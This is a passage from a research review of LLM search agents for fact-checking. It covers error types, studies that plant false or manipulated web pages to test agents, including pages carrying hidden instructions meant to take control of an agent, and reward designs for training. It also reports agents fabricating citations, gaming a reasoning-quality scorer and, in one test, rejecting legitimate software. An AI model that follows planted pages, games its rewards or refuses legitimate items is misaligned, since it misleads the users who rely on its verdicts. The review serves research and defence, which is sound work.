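| Followed an unproductive trail | 26 | 5 |
| Stopped too early | 18 | 174 |

Requiring GPT-5 mini to gather more evidence before it stops would address its largest group of errors. The same change would do little for MiroThinker, which usually kept searching but wrote poor queries or overlooked what it had found. The tool agent in Pavlíček and colleagues' audit resembles MiroThinker, since it searched for a long time and then left out some of the evidence it had found.

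These counts are inexact because GPT-5 assigned the labels in Yu and colleagues' study, and models are unreliable at labelling errors. Wang and colleagues tested several models and methods on locating errors in 1,000 trajectories, and the best combination found the first error in only 24.1% of them. Human annotators don't fully agree with each other either. In Wan and colleagues' study, on average, 63% of the errors that one annotator recorded overlapped with the other's.

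The final answer is a poor substitute for such labels, because 36.9% of the successful trajectories in Wang and colleagues' collection also contained an error. *Beyond Fluency* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording how far into a run the first error occurs, since an early error suggests a problem with planning or retrieval. This measure is sensible, but for now it would need human reviewers.

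Tracing reference evidence involves less interpretation, because a program can compare the passages the judge received with those the annotators marked. This method works only on claims that have these annotations. For other claims, developers can still save the passages sent to the judge and the judge's verdict as it stood before any rule changed it, which is enough to catch an error like the one on Labor Day.

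## Misleading and conflicting search results

A judge can read its evidence correctly and still give a wrong verdict if the evidence is false. This risk is greater when checking a claim than when answering an ordinary question, because the query usually contains the statement in doubt. When someone searches for a rumour about a political candidate, the pages that best match the rumour's wording include the ones that spread it. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), an audit of AI agents, includes a real article of this kind, which wrongly attributed views about the 9/11 attacks to the US Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed.

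Searching for a claim's exact wording can also lead to a fact-check, if anyone has written one, but the claim is often a poor query. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, searched for the exact wording of 20 claims and found complete evidence for six, compared with 16 when they used questions written by human annotators. A neutral question also avoids favouring pages that repeat the claim.

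Search results often include unreliable pages even when nobody is trying to deceive an agent. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that 4.3% of 8,933 top-ranked search results came from content farms or similarly unreliable sites. If these results were spread randomly across searches, about a third of ten-result lists would include at least one. The researchers also asked an agent 1,000 health questions with and without search. Searching changed its yes-or-no answer to 46 of them, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

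### Four kinds of misleading result

Search results can mislead when they were accurate at the time of writing but are now outdated. In November 2020, the American politician Morgan Griffith claimed that the US had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, so a page from early 2018 would support the claim. But it would predate the estimated 3.4% rise in carbon dioxide emissions in 2018.

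Copies of one source can look like independent support. If a company announces that its new battery lasts twice as long, twenty news sites may print the announcement, but the company is still the only source.

Reliable sources can also disagree. Police records may show that violent crime fell in a year when a household survey shows that it rose, since many victims never go to the police. An agent that finds only one of the two will be overconfident in its verdict.

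Finally, some pages are created to deceive people. Dong and colleagues describe a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code that ChatGPT had taken from a scam page on GitHub, a site for sharing software. The code exposed the developer's private key.

A search agent should look for a newer page when a result is outdated, trace copied claims to their origin, report disagreements between sources, and discard unreliable pages. It often can't tell from the page alone which of these problems it faces.

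Even a true page can mislead if it answers a slightly different question. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added factual pages about closely related questions to the collections that agents searched. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3.

### How one word in a query changes the results

Changing a single word in a query can change which pages an agent sees. In *RE-Searcher*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025) changed agents' queries by adding a word, deleting one or swapping in a synonym. They used an embedding model to score how similar the results were before and after each change, with 1 meaning the same content. Many pairs scored below 0.6, which shows that the search returned different text, though not necessarily worse text.

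The team also ran several agents twice on the same questions. GPT-4o got 8.3% of the questions right in one run and wrong in the other. Small Qwen 2.5 models with only brief training in how to search got about as many questions right just once as they did both times, or more. Some of this variation comes from randomness in the model's wording, which a sensitive search engine amplifies.

To catch misleading results, the agent must write a goal with each query, such as finding the year a film came out. After reading the results, it must state whether they meet the goal, and if they don't, it rewrites the query. In one run, the search returned a novel with the same title as the work in question. The agent noticed, changed one keyword and found the right page. During training, GPT-4o mini checks the agent's judgements of the results, and the agent earns a small extra reward for each correct one.

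The 7-billion-parameter version of RE-Searcher answered 44.9% of questions correctly, averaged over seven question sets, compared with 43.1% for the better version of Search-R1. When the researchers altered a word in the first query, the share of answers that went from right to wrong was 8.6 points lower for RE-Searcher than for Search-R1. Removing the reward for correct judgements lowered RE-Searcher's average accuracy by only 0.8 points.

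None of these tests involved claims or false pages. The method checks whether the results answer the agent's question, so a page with the wrong release year passes just as a correct page does.

### Agents shown one unreliable website

Dong and colleagues tested what happens when an unreliable page reaches the agent. They used a language model to write 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: misinformation, bias, advertising, harmful output and instructions hidden in a page to take control of the agent. Each case pairs an ordinary question with one unreliable website, which a program added to the real results of the agent's first search. Another model judged whether the final answer passed the problem on to the user. Human reviewers agreed with over 95% of its judgements.

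The team ran 17 models in up to three set-ups: single-pass retrieval, searches chosen by the model, and a "deep research" program that planned a longer investigation. The team tried the third with only five models. The table shows failure rates in late 2025 for the first two.

| Model | One search, all risks (%) | One search, misinformation (%) | Own searches, all risks (%) | Own searches, misinformation (%) |
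|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5 | 96.7 | 77.8 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5 | 93.9 | 70.8 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 92.8 | 58.5 | 83.8 |
| o4-mini | 60.2 | 76.1 | 43.8 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5 | 18.4 | 35.6 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.8 | 18.1 | 4.6 | 10.6 |
| Average of 17 models | 63.1 | 72.9 | 49.3 | 61.4 |

Every model in the table did better when it chose its own searches. Deep research lowered GPT-4.1 mini's failure rate further, to 57.4%. More searching lets an agent compare sources, but the experiment's design also helped, because the bad page appeared only in the first search. A false claim that many sites repeat could turn up in every search.

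The team measured these rates only on cases in which an agent running on Qwen3-8B had failed with the bad page and behaved properly without it. This makes the test harder than a random sample of questions, especially for Qwen3-8B, so the rates don't estimate how often agents mislead people in ordinary use.

The team tried two defences in the single-search set-up. A warning in the prompt about unreliable websites had little effect. Having GPT-4.1 mini screen the results first cut failures by roughly half, though it caught only 44.2% of the bad pages, mostly those barely disguised as genuine. GPT-4.1 mini could recognise some unreliable pages when that was its only task, but it often relied on such pages when answering a question. Returning more results per search also lowered the failure rate, probably because the bad page then made up less of the evidence.

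### Newer models and harder tests

Two 2026 experiments found much larger effects, including on models that did well in SafeSearch. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four invented webs with 15,476 articles in total and put one false article at the top of the agent's first search results.

*DRNoise* (2026) is a set of 100 research tasks about invented organisations. In one task, the agent must combine certificate and delivery records to identify the supplier that had a valid safety certificate on a given date and delivered all its March shipments on time. The experimenters then added a short trade review that named the wrong supplier, and left all the records in place.

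| Test | Model | Accuracy without the false page (%) | Accuracy with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Ozgur | GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 |
| Shah and Ozgur | o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 |
| *DRNoise* | GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 |
| *DRNoise* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 |
| *DRNoise* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 |

In both tests, the model can't recognise the false statement from memory, and no single true page contains the whole answer. The tests therefore resemble checking a new rumour more than checking a well-documented claim. When *DRNoise* replaced one set of records with a report that stated the right answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false page present rose from 12% to 63%. A published correction can therefore help an agent a lot if the agent finds it.

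The false page also made GPT-5.4 stop sooner, after 4.5 searches on average instead of 7.1. When it received all the records at once, it got 91 of the 100 tasks right despite the false page, so it could usually resolve the conflict once it had the evidence. In Shah and Ozgur's test, GPT-5 searched about as much with the false article as without it, and the models stayed confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool were right 93% of the time with the false article present, though the sample was small.

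Instructions helped most when they were specific. A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12% to 28%, while two instructions to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised it to 64% and 67%. The people who wrote those two instructions knew the trap in advance, so the gain would probably be smaller against an unfamiliar one.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on requests for recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology. Manipulated search results led Gemini 3 Flash to endorse the planted product or service in 31.4% of cases, GPT-5.4 mini in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

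But low rates like these can hide other problems. In a smaller test about add-ons for a software agent, Claude rejected the legitimate software or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases with unmanipulated search results. A fact-checker that suspicious would refute true claims or abstain from judging them. GPT-5.4 mini had the opposite problem and recommended an invented add-on in all 10 manipulated cases.

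### Counting sources that are not independent

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a news site is three times more likely to report it if it is true than if it is false. One report then raises the probability that the claim is true to 75%. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which raises the probability to about 96%. If the second and third reports were copied from the first, the probability stays at 75%.

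Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash failed more often as the number of seemingly independent sources grew. Its failure rate was 39% with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same source had almost no effect. Giving more weight to several sources is sensible, but the model didn't establish that they were independent.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, found instead that misleading documents beyond the first had limited influence, while a source's apparent authority and style mattered more. Chen and colleagues measured the increase in one model, so it may not hold for others. In both studies, a page's position in the results made little difference.

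Chen and colleagues recommend tracking where each piece of evidence came from and checking whether sources are independent. An agent can look for shared wording, compare dates and follow citations back to the earliest page. These checks catch reprints, but they may miss that two reporters separately quoted the same mistaken official.

### Conflicting evidence as a verdict

When good sources disagree, the correct verdict may be that the evidence conflicts. Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore let AVeriTeC's annotators record several answers to one question. Systems almost never get the conflicting-evidence label right.

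Akhtar and colleagues describe a 2025 competition on 1,000 new claims, in which seven teams entered systems built on open models. Each system had to run on one graphics processor, average at most a minute per claim, and search a fixed store of web pages. A verdict counted only if the system's evidence covered more than half the facts in the annotators' evidence.

| Reference label | Share of claims (%) | Score of the winning system | Average of the seven systems |
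|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 71.9 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Supported | 22.2 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Not enough evidence | 4.2 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Conflicting evidence/cherrypicking | 1.7 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

No system scored above 0.1 on either "conflicting evidence" or "not enough evidence". Only 17 claims were conflicting, so the winner's 0.06 on that label amounts to one correct verdict. The evidence rule lowers every score in the table, but it can't fully explain the low scores on these two labels. Human raters also gave verdicts on samples of the evidence the systems had found. When the raters judged the evidence to be conflicting, the systems agreed only 6% of the time and usually answered "refuted". The systems agreed 24% of the time when the raters chose "not enough evidence", compared with 77% for "refuted" and 80% for "supported".

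Conflicting evidence is hard to identify partly because an agent has to find both sides. If it stops at the first page that seems to settle the claim, it will miss any good source that disagrees. One team tried to save model calls by assigning the two rare labels from embedding similarity alone, and scored zero on both. Similarity shows that a passage is about the same subject as the claim, but a passage that contradicts the claim can be just as similar as one that supports it.

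Applying the label also requires judging which evidence matters. AVeriTeC's annotators marked Griffith's emissions claim as conflicting because emissions rose in 2018. But emissions had fallen by about 12% since 2007, and a 3.4% rise would undo only a quarter of that. A reader could reasonably call the claim supported.

Teams also had little reason to work on these labels, because never using them would add errors on at most 5.9% of the claims. Some teams dropped them. This makes sense in a competition, but the resulting fact-checker gives definite verdicts on the claims that call for caution.

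### Ranking sources by reliability

If an agent called the evidence conflicting whenever two pages disagreed, it would give that label to nearly every false claim, because almost every false claim has a page that repeats it. The agent has to decide which sources deserve weight, and this is the main argument for ranking them by reliability.

Models already respond to how a source looks, but badly. In *DRNoise*, GPT-5.4 adopted a false answer in 54% of the tasks it had previously solved when the answer came from an anonymous forum post, compared with 84% when it came from a trade review and 83% when it came from an official-looking audit report. Anyone can imitate the style of an audit report, but a rating tied to the publisher's identity is harder to exploit because a deceiver would have to get the page onto a trusted site. Professional fact-checkers also assess credibility and independence,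 and *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) turned one agency's guidelines into instructions for agents.

The objection to ranking sources is that rankings carry their makers' biases. Akhtar and colleagues warn that acting on verdicts from biased methods, including automatic rankings of evidence, can do harm. If raters mostly know large English-language outlets, a local newspaper in Kenya may rank below an American site that has never sent a reporter there. Ratings could also shift the political leaning of the sources an agent cites. And a single score per publisher is crude, because a ministry may be the best source on its own budget but a poor one on whether it broke the law.

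It is safer to use source ratings to decide how much checking a page needs than to filter pages out. A low-rated page can still contain a court document or a full recording that settles the claim, and a highly rated page can be out of date. Developers can look for bias in the ratings by running the same claims with and without them, then comparing the errors by region and by the speaker's political party.

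## Training agents to verify claims

Training a search agent to answer questions may teach it the wrong habits for checking claims. An agent asked who directed a film can usually stop at the first page that names a director. If it stops just as early when checking a rumour, it may stop at a page that repeats the rumour. It also needs to look for evidence against the claim and abstain when the evidence is insufficient, but training on questions usually doesn't reward either behaviour.

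### Learning to search by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts at each question, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. This method doesn't need complete trajectories for the model to copy, unlike the fine-tuning Yao and colleagues did with ReAct in 2022.

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied this to search with a very simple reward. Their agent, a Qwen 2.5 model, could search Wikipedia a limited number of times, and each search returned three passages. It earned 1 if its final answer exactly matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for good queries or careful reading.

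A trajectory also contains the retrieved passages, which the model didn't write. Jin and colleagues left those passages out of the training update, so that the model learned only from its own thoughts, queries and answers. When they included the passages, average accuracy fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% over seven question sets. Single-pass retrieval with a model of the same size scored 30.4%, and a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason without searching scored 27.6%. Rewarding only the answer can therefore teach a model to search. But *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) found that agents trained this way sometimes answered without searching, repeated a query or wrote a search command the program couldn't run, and that they were right less often when they did.

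### Why guessing pays

Every training question in Search-R1 has an answer, and a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested how Search-R1's training affects abstention by deleting the passages that contained the answers. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B abstained on 47% of these questions. After at most 100 training steps, it abstained on 3% to 14%, depending on the training run.

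They also tested what happens when eight reworded copies of a false answer appear and the true source can still be found. Search-R1 switched to the false answer on 66% of the questions it had otherwise got right, compared with 61% for the model it was trained from, a small difference. An agent that Yang and colleagues trained with the same kind of reward found the true source in 31% of trajectories, compared with 20% for the untrained model. But when it missed the source, it followed the copies more often than the untrained model did.

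An obvious remedy is to penalise wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. If the agent has probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is better than abstaining only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

When λ = 1, the agent should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Search-R1's reward corresponds to λ = 0.

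The size of the penalty may not have the intended effect. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the attempts at one question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If all the attempts are either wrong or abstentions, the penalty size, λ, cancels out, and a tiny penalty pushes the model towards abstaining as strongly as a large one. With λ = 0.1, Yang and colleagues' model soon abstained on 61% to 79% of questions it could have answered. They fixed this by leaving out the division.

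Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, rewarded abstention instead. A fixed reward of just 0.05 made an agent with no earlier search training abstain on 99.9% of questions, presumably because abstaining is much easier than learning to search. They got better results by first training the agent on example trajectories, then giving it a larger reward for abstaining on questions it had usually got wrong. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while its accuracy over all questions fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

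Datasets of claims avoid part of the problem because they often include a "not enough information" label, so an agent can earn the full reward for abstaining when it should. But an agent can guess the right verdict from three or four labels much more easily than it can guess a name or a date.

### Teaching OpenFC from corrected examples

In *OpenFC* (September 2026), Wang, Qiu and colleagues trained an agent specifically to check claims. It runs on Qwen3-8B and has two tools. One searches Google and returns snippets. The other opens a page and uses a second model, gpt-oss-20b, to summarise it according to the agent's current aim. The agent can make up to 30 tool calls before it answers "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information".

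The first stage of training produces examples for Qwen to copy. A larger agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, works through claims, and GPT-5.1 reviews every step after the first:

1. Tongyi writes a thought and proposes a search, a page to open or a verdict.
2. GPT-5.1 reads the claim, the previous step and its result, and the proposal. It doesn't see the reference verdict.
3. GPT-5.1 keeps the proposal or rewrites it. If the evidence doesn't justify a proposed verdict, it corrects the reasoning and Tongyi has to choose again.
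4. The program carries out the step, and Tongyi continues from the result.

GPT-5.1 has to improve a poor query before the program runs the tool, because a better query returns different pages. Editing the trajectory afterwards would leave the poor query's results in place.

The team kept a trajectory only if it ended with the right verdict, followed the required format and contained more than three tool calls. This left 4,361 trajectories, of which 1,997 end in "refuted", 1,491 in "supported", 591 in "conflicting evidence" and 282 in "not enough information". The claims come from the training splits of AVeriTeC, SciFact (scientific claims) and QuanTemp++ (claims about numbers and dates). Because of the rule about tool calls, Qwen's training data had no examples of an agent settling an easy claim with one search. After this stage, Qwen made 9.9 tool calls per claim, up from 2.3.

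### Rewarding OpenFC on unsolved claims

For the second stage, Qwen checked each training claim three times, and the team dropped the claims it got right every time. The remaining set has 7,483 entries, of which Qwen had got 4,794 right once or twice and 2,689 never. The team also balanced the labels, apparently by repeating some claims, since AVeriTeC has only 282 training claims labelled "not enough information" and the set contains 556.

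The agent then made eight attempts at each claim. The reward for an attempt is

R = verdict + w × tool bonus + format

The verdict is worth 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Well-formed thoughts and tool calls earn 0.05. The tool bonus is at most 0.15, and its weight w depends on how many calls the attempt made:

w = 2^(−⌊(t − tₘᵢₙ) / 2⌋), but never more than 1

Here t is the number of tool calls, and tₘᵢₙ is the fewest calls in any correct attempt with more than three. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, so the bonus halves for every two extra calls. Attempts with three calls or fewer get no bonus. If no correct attempt has more than three calls, none of the eight attempts gets a bonus.

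Suppose the shortest qualifying correct attempt made five calls, and every attempt followed the format.

| Attempt | w | Tool bonus earned | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 5 calls | 1 | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| Right, 6 calls | 1 | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| Right, 7 calls | 1/2 | 0.075 | 1.125 |
| Right, 10 calls | 1/4 | 0.0375 | 1.0875 |
| Right, 3 calls | 0 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Wrong, 5 calls | 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

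Under the published formula, a wrong attempt can also earn the bonus, but it never scores higher than a right one. More questionably, a right verdict earns more after ten calls than after three. The team wanted to stop the agent from ending its searches too early, but the rule also discourages it from settling easy claims quickly, which adds to the over-search described earlier.

During training, claims labelled "conflicting evidence" count 1.2 times as much as supported and refuted ones, and claims labelled "not enough information" count 1.5 times as much. The team also ignores tool calls that failed for outside reasons, such as a website being down, so that the agent doesn't learn to avoid a sensible action.

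### How well OpenFC verifies claims

The agents in the table all used the same prompt, tools and limit of 30 calls, and the tools blocked published fact-checks and pages newer than the claim. Qwen3-8B is the model before any of this training. Tongyi and MiroThinker are 30-billion-parameter agents that other teams trained for general web research. OpenFC was trained on other claims from the first three datasets, but on none from the last three.

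| Test set | Qwen3-8B (%) | Tongyi (%) | MiroThinker (%) | OpenFC, first stage (%) | OpenFC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 57.8 | 55.6 | 72.6 | 66.2 | 75.4 |
| SciFact | 68.6 | 70.2 | 70.7 | 69.2 | 89.9 |
| QuanTemp++ | 49.9 | 56.4 | 70.6 | 64.5 | 86.9 |
| ClaimPlus (recent claims) | 55.0 | 53.8 | 58.1 | 62.5 | 65.6 |
| Climate-FEVER | 42.3 | 42.9 | 48.0 | 43.7 | 47.2 |
| HealthFC | 30.0 | 35.2 | 42.8 | 40.4 | 57.3 |
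| Average | 50.60 | 52.35 | 60.47 | 57.73 | 70.39 |

OpenFC's average of 70.39% is almost 10 points above MiroThinker's, although OpenFC is a much smaller model and made about half as many tool calls. MiroThinker's result shows that general research training can help with verification, but such training doesn't guarantee good performance. Tongyi barely beat the untrained Qwen3-8B despite making almost four times as many calls.

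OpenFC's lead over MiroThinker averages 12.8 points on the three familiar datasets and 7.1 on the three new ones. Its 57.3% on HealthFC is only slightly above the 56.4% that a program would score by always answering "not enough information". GPT-5.4 with its own web search averaged 65.0% overall, but its 56.1% on the new datasets was about the same as OpenFC's 56.7%.

The results for claims with conflicting evidence suggest that OpenFC partly learned how particular annotators use their labels. The share of these claims it recognised rose from 24% to 68% on QuanTemp++ between the first stage and the finished agent. The share hardly changed on AVeriTeC (25% and 26%) and fell on ClaimPlus and Climate-FEVER. An agent that had got better at noticing disagreement between sources should have improved on all four. OpenFC also recognised only 11% of the AVeriTeC claims labelled "not enough information",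 although claims with this label had extra weight in training.

Training Qwen to imitate the corrected trajectories raised its average by 7.1 points, and reinforcement learning added another 12.7. The team also tested the parts of each stage on four of the datasets, training each version once.

| Training | AVeriTeC (%) | SciFact (%) | QuanTemp++ (%) | ClaimPlus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no corrections | 65.8 | 63.3 | 61.5 | 60.0 |
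| Imitation, GPT-5.1 corrections | 66.2 | 69.2 | 64.5 | 62.5 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 71.6 | 81.4 | 73.6 | 52.5 |
| With label weights | 74.0 | 88.8 | 86.3 | 58.8 |
| With tool bonus | 70.6 | 88.8 | 85.7 | 60.0 |
| With both | 75.4 | 89.9 | 86.9 | 65.6 |

GPT-5.1's corrections added about three points on average, a modest gain given that a large model reviewed nearly every step. Plain reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the three datasets the agent had trained on but lowered it on ClaimPlus by 10 points, or 16 of its 160 claims. With the label weights and the tool bonus, the agent scored three points higher on ClaimPlus than it had after the imitation stage, but that difference is only five claims and could be chance.

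Without label weights, the tool bonus also led the agent to open fewer pages, only 0.6 per claim compared with 2.0 under plain reinforcement learning. Opening a page counts as a call, just as a search does, so an agent can save calls by relying on snippets. The finished agent opened 2.4 pages per claim. Developers who use a bonus like this should check that it isn't discouraging the agent from opening pages.

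### Rewarding the evidence in a medical report

In *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (August 2026), Wang, Ma and Ni trained an agent to write a short report instead of giving only a verdict. The agent, BioCheck, runs on Qwen3.5-4B and searches PubMed, a database of medical research. It can make up to five searches, each returning up to five abstracts. Its report lists the supporting and refuting evidence, with an identifier and a quoted sentence for each paper, followed by a summary and a verdict.

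A right verdict earns 1, as in OpenFC, but the agent can gain or lose as much again through its evidence:

- Up to 0.5 for the share of its queries that join terms with "AND" or "OR".
- Up to almost 1 for supporting evidence, and the same again for refuting evidence. A separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B estimates how strongly each abstract supports or refutes the claim.
- A loss of up to 1 for the share of its evidence that cites a paper the search didn't return, or a quote that doesn't match the abstract.

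The evidence reward for one side is s × (1 − e^(−N)), where N is the number of abstracts on that side and s is their average score. One abstract with a score of 0.9 earns 0.57, and three such abstracts earn 0.86. The agent gets credit for good evidence on either side, even if it contradicts the final verdict, so unlike Search-R1, it has a reason to look for counter-evidence.

The team trained the agent only on SciFact and compared this reward with one for the verdict alone.

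| Qwen3.5-4B agent | SciFact accuracy (%) | HealthFC accuracy (%) | SciFact evidence quality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 80.1 | 70.3 | 66.8 |
| Verdict reward only | 89.0 | 72.2 | 64.0 |
| Verdict and evidence reward | 90.1 | 77.4 | 70.5 |

Rewarding only the verdict gave almost the same accuracy on SciFact as the full reward, which also covers evidence. On the unfamiliar HealthFC claims, the full reward added another five points of accuracy, or 17 of 327 claims. The verdict-only reward lowered the quality of the evidence, while the full reward raised it and cut the rate of fabricated evidence by 19.6 points. Qwen3.5-4B scored the evidence in both training and testing, which could have inflated the quality figures, but GPT-4o ranked the three agents in the same order.

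These tests included only supported and refuted claims, so they don't measure whether the agent abstains when it should. The HealthFC score can't be compared with OpenFC's, because OpenFC also had to recognise the 423 claims labelled "not enough information".

### Giving an untrained agent written instructions

A developer can also change how an agent works without training it. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (October 2026), Chen and colleagues started from two public documents in which the news agency AFP explains how its fact-checkers work. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn the relevant parts into a main instruction file and reference files on tasks such as breaking up a claim, judging a source and checking whether two sources are independent. At each step, the agent chooses which reference files to read.

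The team added these instructions to DEFAME, an existing ReAct-style fact-checking agent, and tested it on 491 AVeriTeC claims using a fixed store of web pages. A smaller test used 199 recent claims and the live web.

| Model | AVeriTeC, without (%) | AVeriTeC, with (%) | Live web, without (%) | Live web, with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8 | 74.8 | 54.5 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.4 | 74.2 | 39.7 | 46.7 |
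| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.9 | 76.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 66.9 | 69.1 | 56.4 | 62.9 |

All the models improved, though the gain for Qwen on AVeriTeC was within the margin of error. Giving the agent AFP's original documents added only 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 1.2 for GPT-4o mini, so the way Claude reorganised them mattered more than access to the text. Most of the gain came from using the instructions during the search, which alone added three of the four points with GPT-4o.

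The instructions make the prompts about nine times as long and raise GPT-4o's cost from 1.1 to 7.0 cents per claim. But GPT-4o mini with the instructions cost 0.4 cents per claim and was more accurate than GPT-4o without them. For a developer with a few thousand claims to check, adding the instructions is probably a better first step than training, since the second stage of OpenFC's training alone took four and a half days on eight high-end processors.

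It is harder to say which approach gives the more accurate agent, because the set-ups differ too much to compare OpenFC's 75.4% on AVeriTeC with the similar scores in the table. For example, DEFAME scored 60.0% with GPT-5.1 in the OpenFC experiments, but Chen and colleagues report 70.8% for DEFAME with the older GPT-4o.

The instructions also made the agent stricter, with mixed results. One claim was that 52% of Nigeria's population lived in urban areas in 2020. Without the instructions, the agent found estimates of 53% to 54% and correctly answered "supported". With them, it required a direct source for the 2020 figure, found none and abstained.

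Another claim attributed a remark about "stupid questions" to Amy Coney Barrett at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing. The agent with instructions found no source for the quote and answered "refuted", which matched the reference label. But it had abstained when it similarly failed to find the Nigerian figure. A search of the full transcript would have justified "refuted", but without one, "not enough information" would have fitted the evidence better.

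### Right verdicts from unsound reasoning

A training program that rewards only the verdict also rewards lucky verdicts like this one, making the agent more likely to reason the same way again. In *Veri-R1*, He, Qian and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that answers "supported" after checking only one part of a claim. They therefore made the reward for the verdict depend on the evidence the agent cites. On supported and refuted claims, the agent earns the full reward only if it cites all the reference evidence. It earns half the reward if it cites more than half of the evidence, and nothing otherwise. An agent that cited only one of the two sentences needed for the Rodney King claim would get no credit for answering "supported".

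The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with this rule and a separate reward for citing the right evidence. On FEVER, the share of correct verdicts rose from 62.8% to 69.6%, and the share of claims with both the right verdict and exactly the right evidence rose from 19.0% to 49.1%. Without the rule, the share of answers that cited all the evidence dropped sharply after about 60 training steps. But the rule requires annotated evidence, which most claims on the open web lack.

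*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by checking whether the agent's reasoning follows from whatever it retrieved. A judge model found that only 56% of Search-R1's thoughts on HotpotQA properly used the search results that preceded them. A version of Search-R1 with an added reward for correct formatting scored only 24%, though its answers were just as accurate. It often went straight from one set of results to the next query without discussing what it had found.

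Xu and colleagues trained a small model to judge whether an agent's thoughts are grounded and added its score to Search-R1's reward with a weight of 0.05. Across seven question sets, the share of grounded thoughts rose from 61% to 70%, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The gain in grounded thoughts may be overstated because the same model supplied the reward and measured the result. The accuracy gain doesn't have this problem and was nearly the same in three repeat runs.

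When Xu and colleagues applied the new reward from the start, the share of grounded thoughts reached 77%, but accuracy stayed at 43.3%, apparently because the agent settled too early on reasoning that the scoring model would rate highly. They therefore trained on answers alone first and then phased in the new reward.

The method was tested on questions, not claims. Like RE-Searcher's check of search results, it can't distinguish true articles from false ones. To learn to doubt false articles, an agent would also need to train on claims for which the search results are misleading.

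## Testing an agent and deciding which verdicts to accept

OpenFC's developers blocked published fact-checks and pages newer than each claim before they tested their agent. Without those blocks it would probably have scored higher, but the score would have measured a different ability. A newsroom that wants to catch old rumours in new wording should leave existing fact-checks in the search results when it tests an agent, because the agent's job is to find them. If the agent will be checking new claims, the test should keep it from finding ready-made answers.

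### New claims and claims already checked

The two tasks differ so much because evidence against a false claim often doesn't exist until a fact-checker writes it. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) gives the example of a claim that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. Nobody had published a page saying that the vaccines would spare sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to a false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, which comes from sharks.

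The researchers studied how journalists had refuted 75 false claims. For 20, the journalists found evidence that directly contradicted the claim. For 49, they had to identify the claim's source or reasoning and show that it was unreliable or didn't support the claim. An agent that only looks for a contradiction will struggle with those 49, unless it finds the journalists' own article.

Many test sets let it do that. MultiFC, a large set of claims from 26 fact-checking organisations, comes with Google results for each claim. Glockner and colleagues used patterns in web addresses and phrases to find leaked evidence for 69.7% of its 16,244 misinformation claims. They also read the evidence for 100 claims that the patterns had missed and found leaks for 32 of them. Only five of the 100 had evidence against the claim and no leak.

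They also trained BERT, a small language model, to predict PolitiFact's ratings from these search results. It was right on 59% of the claims with leaked evidence and 26% of the others. Hiding the claim from the model made little difference (59% and 23%), presumably because it could pick up the rating from the search results.

### Answers the model remembers

Even if the search results contain no leaks, the model may have learned during training whether a claim is true. Lu and Setiawan (2026) tested this in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* by replacing the names, places and dates in 2,554 AVeriTeC claims with placeholders. Without search, Qwen3-14B correctly judged 42% of the true claims to be true in their original form and 13% with the placeholders. Its overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because it called more claims false and most of the claims in the set were false.

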